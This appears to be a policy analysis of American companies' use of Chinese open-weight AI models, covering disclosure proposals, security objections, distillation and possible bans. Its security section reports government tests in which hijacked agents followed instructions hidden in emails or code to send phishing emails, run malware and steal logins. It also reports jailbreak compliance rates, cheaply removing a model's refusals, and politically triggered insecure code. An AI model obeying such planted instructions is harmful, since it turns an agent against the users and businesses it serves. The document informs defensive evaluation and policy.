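SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and renamed the product Grok Build on November 30, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Its terminal tool now supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, according to *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026). Composer 2.5, which began as Kimi, was still on offer in early December, so Grok Build customers could still be using it. Anysphere made little commitment to change this, telling the House committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight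 models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

### Should companies have to tell?

The House report recommends a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials under the heading "Know What Is Running". A provenance standard would give companies a common way to record where a model came from. A bill of materials is a list of components. The idea comes from software, where buyers use such lists to check whether a flaw in one component affects them. For Composer 2, the list might name Kimi K2.5 as the base, Moonshot as its developer, Cursor as the company that trained it further and Fireworks as the host. A company that built Composer into its own product could pass the list on to its customers.

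A disclosure standard would have to define which models a company must list. Before training Composer 2, Cursor tested part of its method on a small Qwen model. The experiment influenced how Cursor trained Composer, but the product contains none of Qwen's weights. A standard that covered only weights would not include Qwen or anything Grok 4.5 learned from Composer's output.

Officials at the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy have discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters. The officials want to discourage reliance on the models without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to the Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support inside the administration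 or would become a formal rule.

Cursor's history is a good argument for some duty to disclose. In March 2026 it had about 50,000 business customers, and those that cared where their coding model came from found out because a developer happened to look at the traffic. Composer 1's users never got an answer. A company that wants to avoid Cursor's embarrassment can name its base model, but it can also hide it by renaming the identifier. Disclosure would also help researchers and officials because, as IANS points out, spending figures reveal little about the use of free models.

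Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. The House committees wrote to Airbnb and DoorDash after their executives publicly praised Chinese models, and to Anysphere after the Composer 2 affair. Cognition, which never named its base model, was not among the three companies they examined. A disclosure requirement for all companies would reduce the incentive to keep quiet.

The objection to the administration's plan is that it would use disclosure to punish companies for something legal. Reuters describes the idea as a "name and shame" campaign. Parts of the administration have tried to discourage these models before. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List in 2025, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence.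 Companies therefore have some reason to see a public list as a substitute for a ban that officials couldn't agree on.

The public would also learn little about risk from a disclosure that a company uses Qwen, because the company could be sending customer data to Alibaba's servers or running a modified copy on its own. A spokesperson for Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, said the company had "substantially retrained" its version of Qwen and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. The plan as reported applies to companies, although Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

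Moolenaar, who supports the plan, argues that risks remain even when American companies run the models themselves, and calls disclosure "an important step in managing" them. That is a reason to tell the people who rely on a product. A list passed from seller to buyer would inform them more precisely than a notice on a website. It could cover models from every country and record who hosts them and how they were changed. Companies would probably need such a list for the website plan anyway, because a company that buys its coding agent can't post what its supplier hasn't told it.

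## What are the security objections, and why do many companies stay away?

American officials and lawmakers raise four main objections to Chinese models. They fear that customers' data could reach the Chinese government, that the models may misbehave in ways users don't notice, and that American companies could come to depend on suppliers under Beijing's authority. They also accuse the developers of copying American models. Running a Chinese model on American servers addresses most of the concern about data, but much less of the other three.

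### Data reaching China

In their April letter to Airbnb, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee based their argument about data on two Chinese laws. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", and the Cybersecurity Law requires them to give the authorities technical help on request. A Chinese developer that receives prompts through its API may therefore have to hand them over. The chairmen argued that many prompts together could expose a company's internal logic, security arrangements and customers, though one alone may reveal little.

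They cited no case in which Alibaba had handed over an American customer's prompts. The argument doesn't depend on such a case, because a company can't find out what happens to its data after sending it to a server under Chinese jurisdiction.

The chairmen limited this argument to remote APIs, and in November their committees largely accepted that American hosting reduces the risk. A file of weights can send data only through the software that runs it, and the company or its host controls that software.

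The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also focused on DeepSeek's own service when it ordered civilian agencies to remove the company's products. It objected that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that users give the company personal information when they create an account, and that researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in its iPhone app, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). But the department warned that the models themselves "may contain malware", which would affect downloaded copies too. A company can scan the files and block outgoing connections from the server that runs the model. Blocking connections is harder with an AI agent, which often needs them to do its job, so its safety depends partly on how the model behaves.

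### Hidden or skewed behavior

The most detailed public tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing center. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or code file that an agent will read. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow such instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

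CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Hijacking is the most serious of these weaknesses for a business whose agent reads strangers' messages or code. But NIST's summary does not give the rates behind the 12-to-1 ratio, which could be 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also used the results to promote American AI. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to be wary of the department's conclusions,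 but it does not by itself cast doubt on the measurements.

According to the chairmen's letter, the security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek became significantly more likely to write insecure code when a prompt contained terms that are politically sensitive in China. An ordinary security review could miss this, because few reviewers would think to mention a banned political movement in a coding request. The finding doesn't show that anyone planted the flaw, which could also be a side effect of training the model to avoid those subjects.

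The chairmen went further and told Airbnb that Qwen "introduces identical structural vulnerabilities", because Alibaba must follow the same censorship rules as DeepSeek. This inference is weak because the Chinese rules they cite govern what AI services may tell the public, which has no obvious connection with resistance to hijacking. Two developers can also train their models to comply in different ways, with different side effects.

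Later tests support the inference for political answers, but not for hijacking. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, roughly as many as those of the DeepSeek model it had found most censored. In English the figure was only 7 percent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The comparison included a Qwen model, but it didn't test for hijacking or insecure code. Zhipu is subject to the same censorship rules as DeepSeek, but in July 2026 CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

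Chinese testers have found problems in Qwen models as well. In July 2025 the research institute CAICT assessed 15 models, nine of them Qwen, for safety and security. It rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk and nine medium risk, according to the newsletter ChinAI. CAICT anonymized most of the results, but since only four models did better than medium, at least five of the Qwen models must have been rated medium or worse.

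None of these tests covered a model that an American company had trained further. Further training might remove a weakness, leave it in place or add a new one, so Airbnb can't assume that its version of Qwen behaves like the original. It could run the same hijacking attempts on both versions to find out, and a company with a coding model could repeat the same tasks with and without politically sensitive terms. Limiting an agent's permissions helps whatever the tests show, because an attacker can't trick a support assistant into issuing a refund if it has no permission to issue one.

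Some of the House committees' newest evidence concerns the danger that attackers can use the models too. Bot Mutiny reports their finding that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. The model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. In their foreword, the chairmen also cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. These are reasons to worry about publishing powerful weights, but a company such as Airbnb would not protect banks from these attacks by giving up Qwen.

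### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen think the problem will be worse with AI, because renamed copies of a model are hard to trace.

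They are right about that, but replacing a known copy of a model is usually easier than replacing a cell tower's radio. DoorDash told them it could move most of its uses almost immediately. The supplier also has less power over a downloaded model, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

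Beijing could still keep the next version of Qwen from Airbnb. A company left with an old model would soon fall behind competitors with newer ones unless it found a good replacement. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees also say that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with state support, which suggests prices could rise when the support ends.

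American open-weight models have been weaker. In the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best of them came tenth, behind six Chinese models. CAISI's scores from late 2025 show the gap in more detail:

| Test | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 42.6 | 56.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.2 | 83.8 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 72.9 | 84.3 |
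| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 49.5 | 40.0 |

Kimi led on seven of the eight benchmarks CAISI used. But in their first months on Hugging Face, Kimi had less than 5 percent as many downloads as gpt-oss. Many developers evidently wanted an American open model even if it wasn't the best one.

The House committees recommend an American open-weight initiative, and Congress has advanced a bill to promote such models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Recent American price cuts help companies that buy access through an API but not those that want to hold the weights themselves, which could also consider the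 French developer Mistral.

### Distillation

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, using fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from. Moonshot allegedly used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Alibaba allegedly used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's customer service and its work as an agent, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

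Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies date Alibaba's campaign to late 2025, so Airbnb had probably already chosen the version Chesky praised that October when most of the alleged copying took place.

Some distillation by Chinese developers is publicly documented. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers published a paper describing how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The dispute is mostly about scale, deception and whether the practice amounts to theft. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms.

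The Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and dismissed the September one as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. The three agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they did not present direct evidence that Beijing had ordered them.

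Sources also disagree about how much the copying has helped Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

For an American company that uses a Chinese model, the distillation accusation is mainly against its supplier. Airbnb doesn't break Anthropic's terms by downloading Qwen, even if Alibaba broke them while training it. According to MeriTalk, the agencies advised American frontier developers to detect suspicious use, subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence. None of these three recommendations was for companies that use the distilled models.

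Users could still suffer indirectly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, argued in April that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company can test for missing guardrails, but it can do less about the legal risk. If the government imposed sanctions on Moonshot, or a court found that Kimi contained stolen trade secrets, a company that had built its product on Kimi might have to replace the model quickly.

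### Why companies hold back

Companies seldom explain publicly why they avoid Chinese models, so the evidence for their reasons comes from official demands and a few corporate statements. Anysphere told the House committees it might phase out the models because of geopolitical risk, a separate concern from bad code or leaked data.

Companies that sell to the government have a more definite reason to stay away. The DHS order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A software company can't sell a civilian agency a tool built on DeepSeek, even if it runs the weights in Virginia and no data leaves the building. It could make a separate version for the government, but using a different model for everyone would often be cheaper. The order names only DeepSeek, but a company choosing a base model today has to guess whether a later order will cover Qwen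 or Kimi.

Other bans are narrower. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). A business with the same concerns can ban staff from using Chinese apps and APIs but still run Chinese models on its own servers. If it is worried about hidden flaws or losing a federal customer, it has to exclude those models too.

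Being known to use a Chinese model is also expensive. The chairmen even asked Airbnb for its board presentations on the models. They also asked whether anyone had audited the weights for backdoors and, if not, whether the company had discussed internally the decision not to. Lawyers have to review such material before a company hands it over, so a smaller company could spend more on answering than it had saved on tokens. The committees may also publish what they learn.

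Those savings have also shrunk since American developers cut their prices. A company might have paid for a long legal and security review to get Kimi's large discount in the spring, but it has little reason to do so now unless it wants to adapt the weights or host them itself.

By contrast, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will, "as always", ignore security to save money. Menlo's spending figures support his prediction for open models, though most spending still goes to closed American models.

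### What is binding, and the case against a wider ban

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law of December 2025 | DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems | In force |
| DHS order, dated July and published in October 2026 | DeepSeek, and products built on it, at civilian agencies | In force |
| No Adversarial AI Act | AI from China and other foreign adversaries at federal agencies | Proposed |
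| House committees' plan | Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure functions | Recommended |

No measure in force stops a private company from using Qwen or Kimi in its own business. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception to the DHS order by giving a "compelling justification" for CISA to review. Moolenaar and a Democratic colleague introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. He was still describing what it would do "if passed" when the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) appeared in October. The committees' plan would go further and also cover contractors and infrastructure operators, with a narrow process for federal waivers.

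A general ban would need a different legal basis. DHS issued its order under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, which doesn't govern which AI models Airbnb runs for its guests. The Entity List also has limits. It mainly controls what Americans may export to a listed company. Zhipu is already on the list, but American enterprises still use its GLM models.

A ban would be difficult to enforce while renamed copies are hard to trace. Officials would also have to decide when a model stops being Chinese. They could plausibly include or exclude Composer 2.5, for example, because Cursor built it on Kimi but trained it much further.

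The main commercial argument against a ban rests on the committees' own finding that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance buyers want. If Congress banned Chinese weights before such an alternative existed, companies that now run models on their own servers might have to send their data to an American developer of closed models instead. They would escape Beijing's influence but lose some of the control over data and suppliers that the chairmen praised in their letter to DoorDash.

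A ban limited to federal contract work would avoid much of this cost, but it would need careful drafting. A contractor's programmers might use a coding agent built on Kimi to write software that itself contains no AI. If the rule covered only what the government receives, it would not address the possibility of insecure code that CrowdStrike's study raised. If it also covered the tools, every contractor would have to find out which models its suppliers use.
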